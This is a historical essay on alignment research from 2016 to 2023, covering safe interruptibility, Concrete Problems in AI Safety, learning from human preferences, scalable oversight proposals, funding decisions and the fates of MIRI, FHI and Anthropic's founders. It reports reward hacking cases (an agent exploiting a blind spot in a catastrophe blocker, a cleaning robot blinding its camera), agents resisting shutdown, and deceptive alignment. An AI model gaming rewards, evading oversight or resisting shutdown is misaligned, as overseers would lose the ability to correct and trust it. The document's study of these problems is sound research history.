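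A simplified version of the warehouse shows the difference. Suppose the robot earns 0 for going outside, then either 1 for carrying a box or 0 for stopping, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. Q-learning values going outside at 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, which is more than the 0.6 for sorting, however often people make the robot stop. If they stop it half the time, Sarsa values going outside at 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so the robot stays indoors. Orseau and Armstrong's fix, Safe-Sarsa, changes one term, replacing the action the robot actually took with one drawn from the robot's own policy. The forced stops then no longer affect the estimate, which rises back to about 0.9 once the robot has finished experimenting.

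The proof for these algorithms assumes a finite number of states and that the agent can get from any state to any other, which rules out irreversible mistakes. Orseau and Armstrong also studied an ideal agent that learns to act well in every deterministic environment a computer could simulate, although no real computer could run the agent. They proved that a version of it is safely interruptible in a weaker, average sense. They offered this as a counterexample to the argument by Bostrom and others that a superintelligent agent might resist being switched off. The counterexample is narrow. In their proof, the probability $\theta$ that the agent obeys a signal to stop rises as $1 - 1/\log(t+1)$, where $t$ is the number of steps, so after a million steps the agent would still ignore about 7% of these signals.

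Orseau and Armstrong also pointed out a case their method does not cover. If people switch a robot off at two o'clock every night, it should leave its work in a safe state beforehand. A robot that learns to act as if nobody will ever interrupt it has no reason to do so. The building-site failure in the shutdown-button paper has much the same cause, so this part of the problem remained when the work moved from planning to learning.

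MIRI (2016) welcomed the paper as a new approach to corrigibility. Hassabis and Legg both pinned tweets about it, and more than a hundred media articles mentioned it, many because of the phrase "big red button". The paper was about keeping an agent from learning to avoid an off switch, but the coverage often gave the impression that DeepMind had invented the switch itself, which is easy to build.

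### Concrete Problems in AI Safety

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* proposed experiments, whereas Orseau and Armstrong's paper was still mainly a set of theorems about idealised agents. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané of Google Brain, Google's other AI laboratory, wrote *Concrete Problems* with John Schulman of OpenAI, Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford and Paul Christiano of Berkeley. Christiano had one of FLI's 2015 grants and did a small part of his work on the paper as a contractor, including at OpenAI.

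Amodei and colleagues wrote about accidents, by which they meant unintended and harmful behaviour caused by poor design. They described five problems and illustrated each with an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

1. Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way to get its work done.
2. Reward hacking: its reward is for seeing no mess, so it switches off its camera.
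3. Scalable oversight: it should throw away sweet wrappers but keep a lost phone, and people have no time to check every item.
4. Safe exploration: it may experiment with ways of mopping, but must never try putting a wet mop into an electrical socket.
5. Robustness to distributional shift: habits it learned in an office could be dangerous on a factory floor.

Side effects and reward hacking happen because the designer has given the system the wrong objective. The problem of scalable oversight arises when the designer can recognise good work but cannot check it often enough. The other two problems can arise even when the objective is correct, because the system is still learning or has learned from unsuitable data.

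Some of the obvious remedies fail. A designer might penalise the robot for any change to its surroundings, but the robot would then try to stop other people from changing things. The designer could instead compare the result with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing, but doing nothing can be dangerous if the robot is carrying a heavy box. Reward hacking had already happened. In one experiment, an evolutionary algorithm was supposed to produce a circuit that kept time, but it instead produced a radio that picked up regular signals from a nearby computer.

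Most of the suggested experiments were small enough for a graduate student to start on. For scalable oversight, Amodei and colleagues proposed giving a program its reward in only 10% of its attempts at a simple control task and measuring whether it still learned nearly as fast. Later experiments could use Atari games, and then a task where a person supplied the rewards. Among other methods, they suggested training a second model to predict the missing rewards. OpenAI and DeepMind built such a system the following year.

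"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" described the institutes politely but set its approach apart from theirs. It placed FHI and MIRI in a "futurist community", called MIRI's work more philosophical, and noted that neither had paid much attention to modern machine learning. Amodei and his colleagues thought that useful work on accidents didn't require talk of superintelligence, which could make the discussion too speculative. MIRI's theory-first agenda rested on nearly the opposite view. The two groups were still in contact, and the paper's acknowledgements thank Jessica Taylor of MIRI, Daniel Dewey and Holden Karnofsky for discussions and comments.

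Machine learning researchers could work on these problems more easily than on MIRI's, partly because some of them were not new. Safe exploration already had a large literature, as Amodei and colleagues acknowledged, and so did the study of how systems handle unfamiliar data. This overlap with existing research made the subject respectable but also broadened it. Someone who had spent years working on how to keep robot helicopters from crashing could now count as an AI safety researcher without having thought about systems more capable than people. Growth in work labelled "AI safety" is therefore a poor measure of growth in alignment research from 2016 on.

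Another objection is that the five problems put too much of the blame on the machine. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compared three of them with failures of real systems. The categories fitted a range of cases, but a fuller explanation also had to include the people and organisations around the system.

### DeepMind's safety team

DeepMind assembled a recognisable technical safety team in the last months of 2016. Business Insider reported that it had hired Krakovna, Jan Leike and Pedro Ortega into an AI safety group, but could not find out when the group had started. Krakovna wrote that she was joining the group, so it probably already existed in some form, and Orseau had been doing safety research at DeepMind since at least the spring. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* put the team at three to four full-time equivalents at the end of the year, and noted that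 most had only just arrived.

Leike is the clearest case of a researcher moving from an institute to a company. His doctorate was on AIXI, a theoretical ideal agent, according to the Future of Life Institute's *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019). In 2016 he presented a game theory result with two MIRI researchers, and FHI hired him. He left for DeepMind later that year but remained an FHI research associate.

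Krakovna is harder to classify. She told the Future of Life Institute (FLI) that she became convinced of the importance of AI safety as a graduate student, helped to found FLI, and joined DeepMind after finishing her doctorate. But she came from a university, and her work at FLI had been organising rather than technical research. Ortega had a doctorate in machine learning from Cambridge and no apparent link to the institutes. Leike was therefore the only one of the three whom DeepMind hired from an institute's research staff.

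Researchers from the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and DeepMind met every week in 2016 and held monthly seminars, alternating between Oxford and London. FHI reported that Orseau was working with Leike as well as with Armstrong. One of Orseau and Leike's papers won the best student paper prize at the conference where Orseau and Armstrong presented theirs.

Even after these hires, MIRI was still the largest technical group, with seven research fellows. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* put OpenAI and Google Brain at 0.5 to 1.5 full-time equivalents. These company figures are rough because they come from conversations with researchers and hearsay about hiring. The spending figures overstate the companies' share because they are based on an assumed cost of $300,000 a year for each company researcher, including computing. Someone who left a poorly paid institute job for OpenAI could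 therefore add about ten times as much to the field's recorded spending while doing the same amount of work.

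## 2017 to 2019: learning from human feedback and the turn away from pure theory

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, made the fullest argument for basing alignment research on machine learning. In November 2016 he urged researchers to concentrate on "prosaic" AI, meaning a system that can do what people do and that engineers build with known methods such as deep learning, without any new idea about how intelligence works. Prosaic alignment is the work of making such a system pursue what people want.

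Christiano worried that known methods train a system to maximise something easy to measure. He imagined a program that had learned to maximise profit while running a business. It might undercut its human rivals, but it might also extort money and manipulate governments. Shareholders and courts could restrain it while it was weak, but nobody knew how to train it to serve the shareholders' real interests once it was strong.

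Christiano disagreed with people who thought researchers could do nothing useful until they knew what powerful AI would look like. He argued that deep learning already gave a good picture of one plausible kind, and that the existing ideas for aligning it hardly depended on the missing details. He added that even if each possible design needed a completely different solution, researchers could work on the likeliest one. If that design had a one in four chance of being the one that was built, knowing the answer in advance would make their work at most four times as productive.

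Paul Christiano put the chance of "prosaic AI", meaning powerful AI built without fundamentally new ideas about intelligence, at more than 10%. He thought it was likelier if powerful AI came soon, because nobody would have had time to replace deep learning. His estimate now looks cautious, since the leading systems of 2026 still rest on deep learning.

Researchers at MIRI thought that aligning a deep learning system was probably hopeless. Christiano thought nobody could be confident of this, because showing that a problem has no solution requires ruling out every possible approach, and no argument he knew of came close to doing that. If the problem was hopeless, people badly needed to know, because developers would then have to agree among themselves to hold back.

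MIRI gave a long public answer two years later in *2018 update our new research directions* (Soares, 2018). Soares noted that natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, yet people enjoy ice cream and video games and use birth control. Gradient descent, which adjusts a network's numbers step by step to improve its score, might likewise produce a system whose goals only roughly match that score. Soares therefore expected a system built on the principles of the time to be "too opaque to align in practice", even after great progress on its robustness. MIRI wanted to clarify basic ideas such as "optimization" first, and compared proceeding without them to attempting a Moon landing without Newtonian mechanics.

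The comparison with evolution shows that this kind of failure can happen, but not how likely it is in a neural network or whether better training would prevent it. Neither side had much experimental evidence. The two sides also drew opposite lessons from the speed of AI progress. In *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), MIRI reported that its senior staff expected artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people in every area, sooner than before. By Christiano's reasoning, that made prosaic alignment more urgent, while Soares took it as a reason to hurry with MIRI's own programme.

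### The 2017 preference experiment

Christiano had by then joined OpenAI. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) built the kind of system that *Concrete Problems* had proposed. Christiano and Dario Amodei were the paper's OpenAI authors, and Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg worked at DeepMind. The team wanted an agent to learn tasks where people can recognise good performance but cannot easily demonstrate or score it. Their method is an early form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which one model learns to predict people's judgements and a second trains to earn high scores from the first.

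Three processes run at the same time. The agent plays a game or moves a simulated robot, and a standard learning algorithm adjusts its behaviour to earn more predicted reward. A person watches pairs of clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better clip, calls them equal or declines to compare them. The reward model then adjusts to fit all the choices so far, using this formula:

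$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(o^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

Here $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$ are the two clips, $o_t$ and $a_t$ are what the agent observed and did at step $t$, and $\hat r$ is the reward the model predicts for that step. The left-hand side is the predicted probability that a person prefers the first clip. If the model's rewards add up to 2 for the first clip and 1 for the second, that probability is 73%. Totals of 12 and 11 would also give 73%, because only the difference matters. Training adjusts $\hat r$ to raise the predicted probability of the choices people made. Because people sometimes make mistakes even when the answer is obvious, Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance of a random answer, which lowers the 73% to 71%.

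| Task | Comparisons by people | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robotics tasks | 700 per task | Nearly as good as training on the true score |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 per game | Substantial learning on most, but the agent never passed the first level of Qbert |
| Backflips by a simulated hopping robot | 900 | Repeated flips, landing upright |
| Running on one leg, simulated "cheetah" | 800 | Learned in under an hour of human time |
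| Keeping level with other cars in the game Enduro | about 1,300 | Worked for much of the time, but changes of background confused the agent |

The researchers hid the true score from the agent in the robotics tasks and ordinary Atari games, so they could use it to check what the agent had learned. On Enduro, the agent trained on human feedback outperformed one trained on the true score with the standard algorithm, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car. The results with human feedback came from a single run per task, and the researchers made some of the comparisons themselves, including all those for the backflip and the other two new behaviours.

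The experiment also produced a new case of reward hacking. In one set of tests, a program that knew the true score made the comparisons in place of a person. When it made them all at the start of training, the reward model sometimes captured only part of the goal. In Pong, the agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to keep giving feedback as the agent's behaviour changes.

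### Engineers and computers

The computing for such experiments was cheap, even for institutes like MIRI and FHI. Christiano and colleagues put the cost at about $25 for one Atari run on a rented machine with a single graphics chip, and 5,000 human comparisons at the US minimum wage would have cost about $36. The computing for three hundred runs would have cost $7,500, at a time when MIRI was spending close to $2 million a year.

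The institutes were short of people who could make deep reinforcement learning work. The preference experiment needed two learning algorithms, a set of reward models trained alongside the agent, and a way to send clips to contractors and collect their answers. When MIRI started a second research programme, on machine learning, in 2016, Jessica Taylor was its only researcher with much practical experience in the field. MIRI (2017) advertised for software engineers in April 2017. Later that year it cut back work on the programme, according to its *2017 in review* (2018). FHI (2017) expected to spend about £1.3 million that year on all its subjects, and listed machine learning among the areas where it would hire if it had more money.

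Researchers linked to FHI did run one experiment of this kind. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) asked whether an agent could learn an Atari game without ever making a mistake that a human overseer considered catastrophic. Three of the four authors were at Oxford and one was at Stanford, and grants from FHI and the Future of Life Institute paid for the work. They used free software from OpenAI, including its versions of the games and its learning algorithms.

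A person watched the agent for about four and a half hours and blocked every catastrophic move. A second network, the Blocker, then learned to imitate the person and took over. In Pong and Space Invaders it prevented every catastrophe. In Road Runner, where losing a life on the first level counted as a catastrophe, it cut deaths from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001. An earlier version had failed badly because the agent could score more by dying and repeating the easy first level, and after 16 million frames it found a corner of the screen where the Blocker did not detect the danger. Correcting mislabelled frames for twenty minutes and then retraining reduced the deaths twentyfold.

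Saunders and colleagues also worked out why their method would not extend to harder tasks. The human time needed is

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$$

where $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time a person takes over one observation, $\rho$ is the number of observations for every catastrophic one, and $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs. In Pong these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, or a little over four hours in all. But an agent that already mostly avoids catastrophes gives the Blocker few examples to learn from. With $\rho$ at 100,000, the same simple lesson would take 110 days. So a small group could do useful experiments with borrowed tools in 2017. Computing became a serious barrier once researchers applied human feedback to large language models.

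### Three proposals for scalable oversight

A person can tell at a glance whether a robot has landed a backflip, but few people can tell whether a long computer program is safe. A reward model that learns from people's judgements will also learn their mistakes. Scalable oversight, one of the five topics in *Concrete Problems*, therefore has to cover tasks that people cannot easily judge unaided, as well as those they have no time to check. In 2018 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published three proposals for overseeing such tasks.

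Christiano proposed amplification, in which a person splits a hard question into easier ones and hands them to copies of an AI assistant. Together they can answer more than the person could alone. A new model then learns to give the group's answers directly, copies of that model become the next assistants, and the cycle repeats. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo improved in a similar way. Its search through possible moves found better play than its network did alone, and the network learned to predict what the search would find.

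Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate, in which two copies of a model argue for different answers and a person picks the winner. The judge only has to follow the argument, and does not need to be able to find the answer. The scheme depends on the hope that exposing a lie is easier than defending one. Leike and others at DeepMind proposed recursive reward modelling, which extends the 2017 method. People first train simple assistants from their own feedback, then use them to help judge a harder task. For instance, someone assessing a long novel might use one assistant to summarise the plot and another to check for contradictions.

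In *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky doubted that combining good parts would produce a good whole. He imagined a bureaucracy of helpers who each work for one day, are bright enough to learn algebra in that time, and never see the whole project. If the bureaucracy designs something that requires advanced calculus, no helper can tell whether the design serves a good or harmful purpose, so the helpers' decency offers no protection. Yudkowsky also pointed out that it is easier to test whether a program solves a Rubik's Cube than to test whether it does anything else, such as sending hidden phone signals.

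Christiano agreed that these were real difficulties. He hoped to deal with the hidden signals by having a stronger overseer inspect the weaker system's internal workings, and he thought MIRI's own research faced most of the same problems without making them easier. He and Yudkowsky disagreed about how far people can break thinking into small pieces, which the bureaucracy depended on. Christiano suggested finding simple tasks on which their intuitions differed and running the experiment. In the arguments over agent foundations, by contrast, it was hard to say what result would change anybody's mind. Yudkowsky wrote that he was still excited about Christiano's thinking.

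### Open Philanthropy's verdict

Open Philanthropy, which gave away money for Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, had to choose between these approaches. Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, had criticized MIRI in 2012. In 2016, Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers, but decided on $500,000.

The decision followed an unusually thorough review of five results from MIRI's agent foundations research. Seven computer science professors, a graduate student and four technical advisers assessed some of the papers. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. One paper, by Benja Fallenstein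 and Ramana Kumar, impressed its reviewer. MIRI had predicted that, even if its research was going well, reviewers would probably not be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for.

The four advisers were Christiano, Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, who had all co-written *Concrete Problems*. They were well qualified but had publicly committed to a rival approach. That commitment probably made less difference than it might seem, since the outside academics were also unimpressed and Christiano tended to be the most optimistic adviser about MIRI's work.

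Open Philanthropy gave MIRI the $500,000 despite what it called "strong reservations". It thought its own judgement might be wrong, wanted a variety of approaches in the field, and credited MIRI with setting out the alignment problem when almost nobody else was writing about it. It also felt that MIRI deserved something for the time its staff had spent on the review.

Daniel Dewey had moved from FHI to Open Philanthropy, where he led its work on technical AI safety. In 2017 he published a personal assessment of highly reliable agent design, the core of the agent foundations agenda. He thought the research, even if it reached maturity, would have only a 10% chance of significantly helping people to align advanced AI.

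Two reasons alone would have led him to put the chance at about 20%. He knew of no case in which a complete set of axioms for ideal reasoning had helped anyone design or repair a real AI system, and machine learning researchers showed little interest in the work, although several liked other MIRI topics, such as corrigibility. He then halved the figure because training AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of looked more promising. He relied on Christiano's argument that a system needs only a rough model of what people want to infer that they don't want it to kill them. In Christiano's view, such a system would also ask before acting and accept correction, so people could fix its remaining errors later.

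Soares replied that MIRI did not expect anyone to prove an AI system safe or write one without bugs. MIRI worried about small early choices that become very hard to undo, such as how the C programming language has marked the end of a piece of text since the 1970s, which still causes security flaws. He cited Bayes, Turing and Shannon as examples of theory that had proved useful. When Dewey asked which failures the research would prevent, MIRI's side answered that it should help with many of them in a general way, but that individual research problems seldom corresponded to individual failures. That is a reasonable defence of basic science, but it gave a funder little to check.

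Dewey himself raised the best argument against his conclusion. He believed MIRI's decision theory was good philosophy even though few professional philosophers had taken it up, so a lack of outside supporters isn't conclusive. He thought MIRI was about the right size to keep testing its ideas.

### Thirty million dollars for OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017) announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI over three years, twenty times as much per year as it had given MIRI. OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy made a broader offer. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversee its work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy also gave FHI $1,995,425 that month, according to its grant page *Future of Humanity Institute* (2017).

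Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than the money. It reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence on the outcome than any group that worked only on reducing risk. It also thought leading companies would be essential to creating a good place to do technical safety research and to making the subject respectable.

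The size of the grant is therefore a poor measure of what Open Philanthropy thought of OpenAI's alignment research. Most of OpenAI's work aimed to advance the state of the art in AI, and the grant was for general support, so it paid for capabilities research too. Open Philanthropy was buying influence over an organisation it expected to be important. It disclosed that Amodei and Christiano, two of its technical advisers, worked at OpenAI and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The people who judged MIRI's research, those who advised on AI grants and those who worked for the largest recipient overlapped, though this doesn't show that Open Philanthropy's reasoning was wrong.

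In October 2017, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI another $3.75 million over three years, according to the funder's page *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017). That was $1.25 million a year, close to the amount Open Philanthropy had declined to give in 2016. A lack of money therefore cannot explain MIRI's later withdrawal from public research, and Soares said MIRI's improved finances were one reason the new policy was workable.

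### MIRI keeps its results private

In November 2018 Soares announced that MIRI would make its research "nondisclosed-by-default". It would keep most new results internal unless someone decided to release them, usually for a particular safety benefit. MIRI would continue its agent foundations research, but it was now also writing software, much of it in the programming language Haskell, and looking for an alternative to gradient descent that people could understand and align from the start. It wanted to hire engineers for this work.

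Soares's main concern was that a deep insight into alignment might also help people build more capable AI. He thought MIRI could safely publish ideas like interval arithmetic, a way of calculating that keeps track of rounding errors, because it makes results more trustworthy without making computers faster. Other ideas might be more like probability theory, which doesn't sort photographs of cats by itself but became a foundation for machine learning. It is very hard to know in advance which kind of idea one has found.

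He also thought secrecy would speed up the research. MIRI's researchers had noticed that they shied away from ideas they might later regret publishing, and they reported thinking more freely at closed retreats. He thought half-formed ideas were of little use to outsiders anyway. He conceded that secrecy would make it harder for MIRI to recruit people, get criticism from other scientists and show donors what they were paying for.

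MIRI's worry about capabilities was reasonable, but the only evidence that secrecy speeds up research was the researchers' own impressions. The policy also left outsiders unable to judge whether the new work was succeeding, two years after reviewers had found the published work hard to assess. Students who wanted to learn alignment research from recent papers now had much more to read from OpenAI and DeepMind than from MIRI. Because of the policy, paper counts understate MIRI's activity from 2018 on.

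MIRI still published some work, including a paper it had promised in its 2018 fundraiser under the title "The Inner Alignment Problem". The paper appeared in June 2019 as *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) and put the argument from evolution into the terms of machine learning. Outer alignment means giving the training process a score that matches what the designers want. Inner alignment means making sure that, if the system pursues a goal of its own, that goal matches the score.

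"Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) gives the example of an agent trained to find the door in a maze. If every door in training is red, an agent that seeks doors and one that seeks red things earn identical rewards. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, only the agent that seeks doors still does its job. The paper also describes a worse case, deceptive alignment, in which a system understands the training goal but pursues it only as a means to some other end. The 2017 preference method deals with outer alignment, which is whether the training goal matches what people want, so even a perfect reward model would leave this problem unsolved. The paper turned MIRI's objection to prosaic alignment into a question that people with large models could investigate.

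### Where the researchers went

Together, *Trial without Error* and *Risks from Learned Optimization* have nine authors who worked with FHI or MIRI early in the field's growth. The later careers of eight are publicly known, though the exact dates are less certain.

| Researcher | Paper | Later work |
|---|---|---|
| William Saunders | *Trial without Error* | Ought, a non-profit, then OpenAI |
| Girish Sastry | *Trial without Error* | OpenAI, mainly on policy |
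| Andreas Stuhlmüller | *Trial without Error* | Founded Ought |
| Owain Evans | *Trial without Error* | FHI, then Truthful AI, a non-profit |
| Evan Hubinger | *Risks from Learned Optimization* | MIRI, then Anthropic |
| Vladimir Mikulik | *Risks from Learned Optimization* | DeepMind |
| Joar Skalse | *Risks from Learned Optimization* | Doctorate at Oxford |
| Scott Garrabrant | *Risks from Learned Optimization* | Stayed at MIRI |
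| Chris van Merwijk | *Risks from Learned Optimization* | Unclear |

Four of the nine authors later worked for an AI company, and three of those four did alignment research there. Saunders and Hubinger clearly moved from non-profits to companies, but they did so in the 2020s. Mikulik seems closer to a new hire whom MIRI had helped to train. Two papers are far too few to estimate how often researchers joined companies, and these two may exaggerate the rate, because people remember papers whose authors became prominent.

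Some researchers kept ties with the institutes after joining a company. Leike became a research adviser to MIRI early in 2017 while working at DeepMind, according to MIRI (2017). Christiano was a research associate of FHI as well as the head of OpenAI's language model alignment team, according to Filan (2021). By 2021 he had left OpenAI for the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. In *AMA*, Christiano explained that he had left largely because he wanted to do more theoretical work, and that OpenAI was not the best place for it.

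## 2020 to 2023: Anthropic, the decline of the institutes and OpenAI's Superalignment team

In 2020 Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy stopped FHI from hiring. On 21 December that year MIRI announced that its main line of research had largely failed. Eight days later OpenAI announced that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving with a few colleagues to start a new project, which became Anthropic. Over the next three years company alignment teams grew while both institutes shrank, but only a few researchers are known to have moved directly from either institute to a company.

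### FHI under a hiring freeze

FHI was at its largest just before the pandemic, with about 40 staff as well as interns and visitors. In 2018 Open Philanthropy had given it £13.3 million, ten times what FHI had expected to spend in 2017. Sandberg writes that the donation behind this grant was the largest in the Faculty's history at the time. Also in 2018, FHI started the Research Scholars Programme, which gave young researchers two years at the institute, and began funding some doctoral students at Oxford.

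Much of the £13.3 million remained unspent. According to Sandberg, the Faculty had too few administrators to handle the hiring, and from 2020 it froze both hiring and fundraising at FHI. Ough reports that the university occasionally relaxed the hiring freeze after negotiations. FHI's staff had temporary contracts, so a freeze would gradually empty the institute even without dismissals. A scholar who began a two-year post in autumn 2019 would have left by the end of 2021, and FHI could not count on hiring a replacement.

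By June 2022 FHI had no more staff than in 2017. *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* puts the total in 2022 at about 20, with about three people in the main alignment group, which used causal diagrams to study the incentives of AI systems. FHI had still produced useful experimental work during the freeze. Owain Evans and two research scholars helped create a test of whether language models answer questions truthfully, and Ough reports that major developers still use it.

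Some who left set up their own organisations. FHI's largest team, which worked on AI governance, became an independent non-profit in 2021 to escape the Faculty's restrictions, and its founder, Allan Dafoe, took a job at DeepMind. Stuart Armstrong co-founded a small start-up, Aligned AI, in 2022. Ough says other former staff work at leading AI companies, think tanks and government agencies, but nobody has published a count.

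The Faculty has never explained its side in detail. Its chair from 2018, Chris Timpson, declined to be interviewed by Ough. The university answered Ough's questions with a short statement that it regularly considers how best to organise its research and had decided to close FHI. Most of what is known therefore comes from FHI's staff. They complained of excessive paperwork, and one administrator worked out that it took 308 emails to get a small grant into FHI's account after the funder and the university had both approved it.

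Some of the strongest criticism of FHI also comes from former staff, which makes it easier to believe. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former administrator, wrote that the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Ough lists small offences: staff used Gmail instead of the university's system, travelled without risk assessments and left the Faculty paying for a visitor's SIM card. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had built the Research Scholars Programme, resigned in August 2021. In his letter to Nick Bostrom, he wrote that Bostrom put his own research ahead of FHI's relationship with the university. The letter reached the Faculty without Cotton-Barratt's involvement, and Bostrom thought it set FHI back by about a year.

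FHI and the Faculty probably both contributed to FHI's decline. The Global Priorities Institute, another young centre studying very large questions, survived in the same Faculty, so such a centre could exist under the rules. But its research looked more like ordinary academic philosophy, and FHI had grown larger than the Faculty that housed it. None of these accounts gives recruitment by AI companies as a cause of the decline.

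In January 2023 Bostrom published and apologised for a racist email he had written in 1996. The university suspended him while it investigated, and he returned to his duties in August after it concluded that he did not hold racist views. According to the closing statement of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), the Faculty decided later that year not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. FHI shut in April 2024.

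### MIRI abandons its main programme

MIRI was well funded and was not part of a university. Its research team had grown to about 20 people by early 2020. It spent slightly more than $7.4 million that year, partly on moving staff out of Berkeley during the pandemic, and Open Philanthropy alone gave it $4.38 million.

MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reported on the secret search for an alternative to gradient descent that it had begun in 2017. Nate Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He did not know whether MIRI had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard or the theory was wrong. Slow progress was part of the reason they lost hope, because Soares thought an approach that might succeed eventually was no use if powerful AI arrived first.

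Soares's statement is unusually frank for a research organisation, but he did not describe the approaches that had failed. Because MIRI kept these results private, other researchers could learn little from several years of work except that MIRI had stopped believing in it.

Research on agent foundations continued on a smaller scale. Scott Garrabrant published "Cartesian frames", a way of describing agents in which the boundary between the agent and the world depends on how one divides up the situation. The usual model fixes that boundary, with information coming in through one channel and actions going out through another. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel worked on how an agent can reason when the true state of the world is not among the possibilities it is considering, a problem for any agent smaller than its world. Both topics go back to the 2014 agenda's question of how a program can reason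 about a world that contains it.

MIRI expected some staff on the failed programme to leave, some to try to rescue parts of it and others to explore new ideas. Most of the engineers left. Thomas and Eli counted 11 research staff in 2022. The failure did not make Soares and Yudkowsky more hopeful about other people's methods, so they did not adopt them. In a discussion published in 2021, Yudkowsky argued that even if one AI developer behaved sensibly, its rivals would steal its code. MIRI was short of promising ideas but not of funds. At the end of 2021 it had about $30 million in cash and pledges, enough for around five years.

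Evan Hubinger, first author on *Risks from Learned Optimization*, is the clearest case from these years of a researcher moving from an institute to a company. On 5 January 2023, he announced in *Why I'm joining Anthropic* (Hubinger, 2023) that he would start there the following week, after three years as a research fellow at MIRI. He had already worked at a company, OpenAI, before joining MIRI. He found current language models "quite scary" and thought that being closer to them would improve his theoretical and experimental work.

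Hubinger said he had nothing against MIRI and kept the title of research associate there, though he wished it would hire more people. He worried that Anthropic's work on better models would increase competition between companies, but he was impressed that it had left much of that work unpublished. His departure was probably a larger loss to MIRI's public research than one post out of 11 would suggest. When he joined, most of his colleagues' work was secret, but he said in *What I'll be doing at MIRI* that he would try to publish anything he did not think posed a meaningful risk.

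### The split at OpenAI

In the 18 months before Amodei left, OpenAI received a $1 billion investment from Microsoft, in 2019, and launched its first commercial product, which let customers use its models over the internet. The launch came soon after OpenAI introduced GPT-3, then its most powerful language model, in May 2020. Amodei had helped to lead the work on GPT-3. OpenAI (2020) wrote on 29 December that he and "a handful" of colleagues were planning a project that would probably focus less on products and more on research.

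AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021) named the founders as Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and nine other former OpenAI employees. They included Tom Brown, the lead engineer on GPT-3, Jack Clark, the policy director, and the researchers Sam McCandlish and Amanda Askell. Most had left OpenAI in December 2020 or January 2021, and Anthropic registered in California on 3 February. The list omitted Chris Olah, who had also announced he was leaving, according to a comment on *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*.

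About a dozen people moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, which did not in itself change AI companies' combined share of alignment research. That share rose afterwards, when OpenAI replaced some of them and Anthropic recruited more. Amodei and Olah had both been at Google Brain when they wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, so Anthropic was at least the third AI company for each of them. Not everyone who left OpenAI was an alignment researcher; Brown had built large models, and Clark worked on policy.

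Anthropic's early funding came partly from people who had supported the institutes. Jaan Tallinn, an early donor to MIRI, led a $124 million funding round, and Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune paid for Open Philanthropy's grants, took part. Anthropic (2021) said it would spend the money on computing-intensive research into making large AI systems easier to steer and understand. The round was about 17 times MIRI's spending in 2020, and Anthropic raised another $580 million in the next one. Because these were investments that could earn a return, the money would not necessarily have gone to the institutes otherwise.

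### Why the founders left

Amodei has explained the split as a matter of research priorities. In Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023), he said the group believed more strongly than most people at OpenAI that models would keep getting better with more computing power, almost without end, and that size alone would not give a model the right values, so alignment research was needed too. They also trusted one another and wanted to work together. Daniela Amodei gave a similar reason in a 2022 interview, which Matuschak quotes in *Anthropic AI*. She said they wanted to make a focused bet on reliable systems that people could steer and interpret.

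But this does not explain why they had to leave. OpenAI was also building larger models and had an alignment team, and Sam Altman said in the notice of Amodei's departure that safety was a priority for the whole company. *Rebel AI group raises record cash after machine learning schism* (Waters and Kruppa, 2021) cited two people familiar with the split, who described a disagreement over OpenAI's direction after the Microsoft investment.

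A longer account by the Wall Street Journal, which To Vima reprinted in 2026, also describes years of quarrels over power and credit. In 2018 Amodei agreed to stay only if two of OpenAI's founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, were not in charge. He then learned that Altman had told both men they could fire Altman if they thought he was doing a bad job. Amodei later fought to keep Brockman off the language model project, and felt that Altman played down Amodei's part in OpenAI's success. When Altman went to Amodei's house in late 2020 to ask him to stay, Amodei said he would have to report directly to the board and could not work with Brockman.

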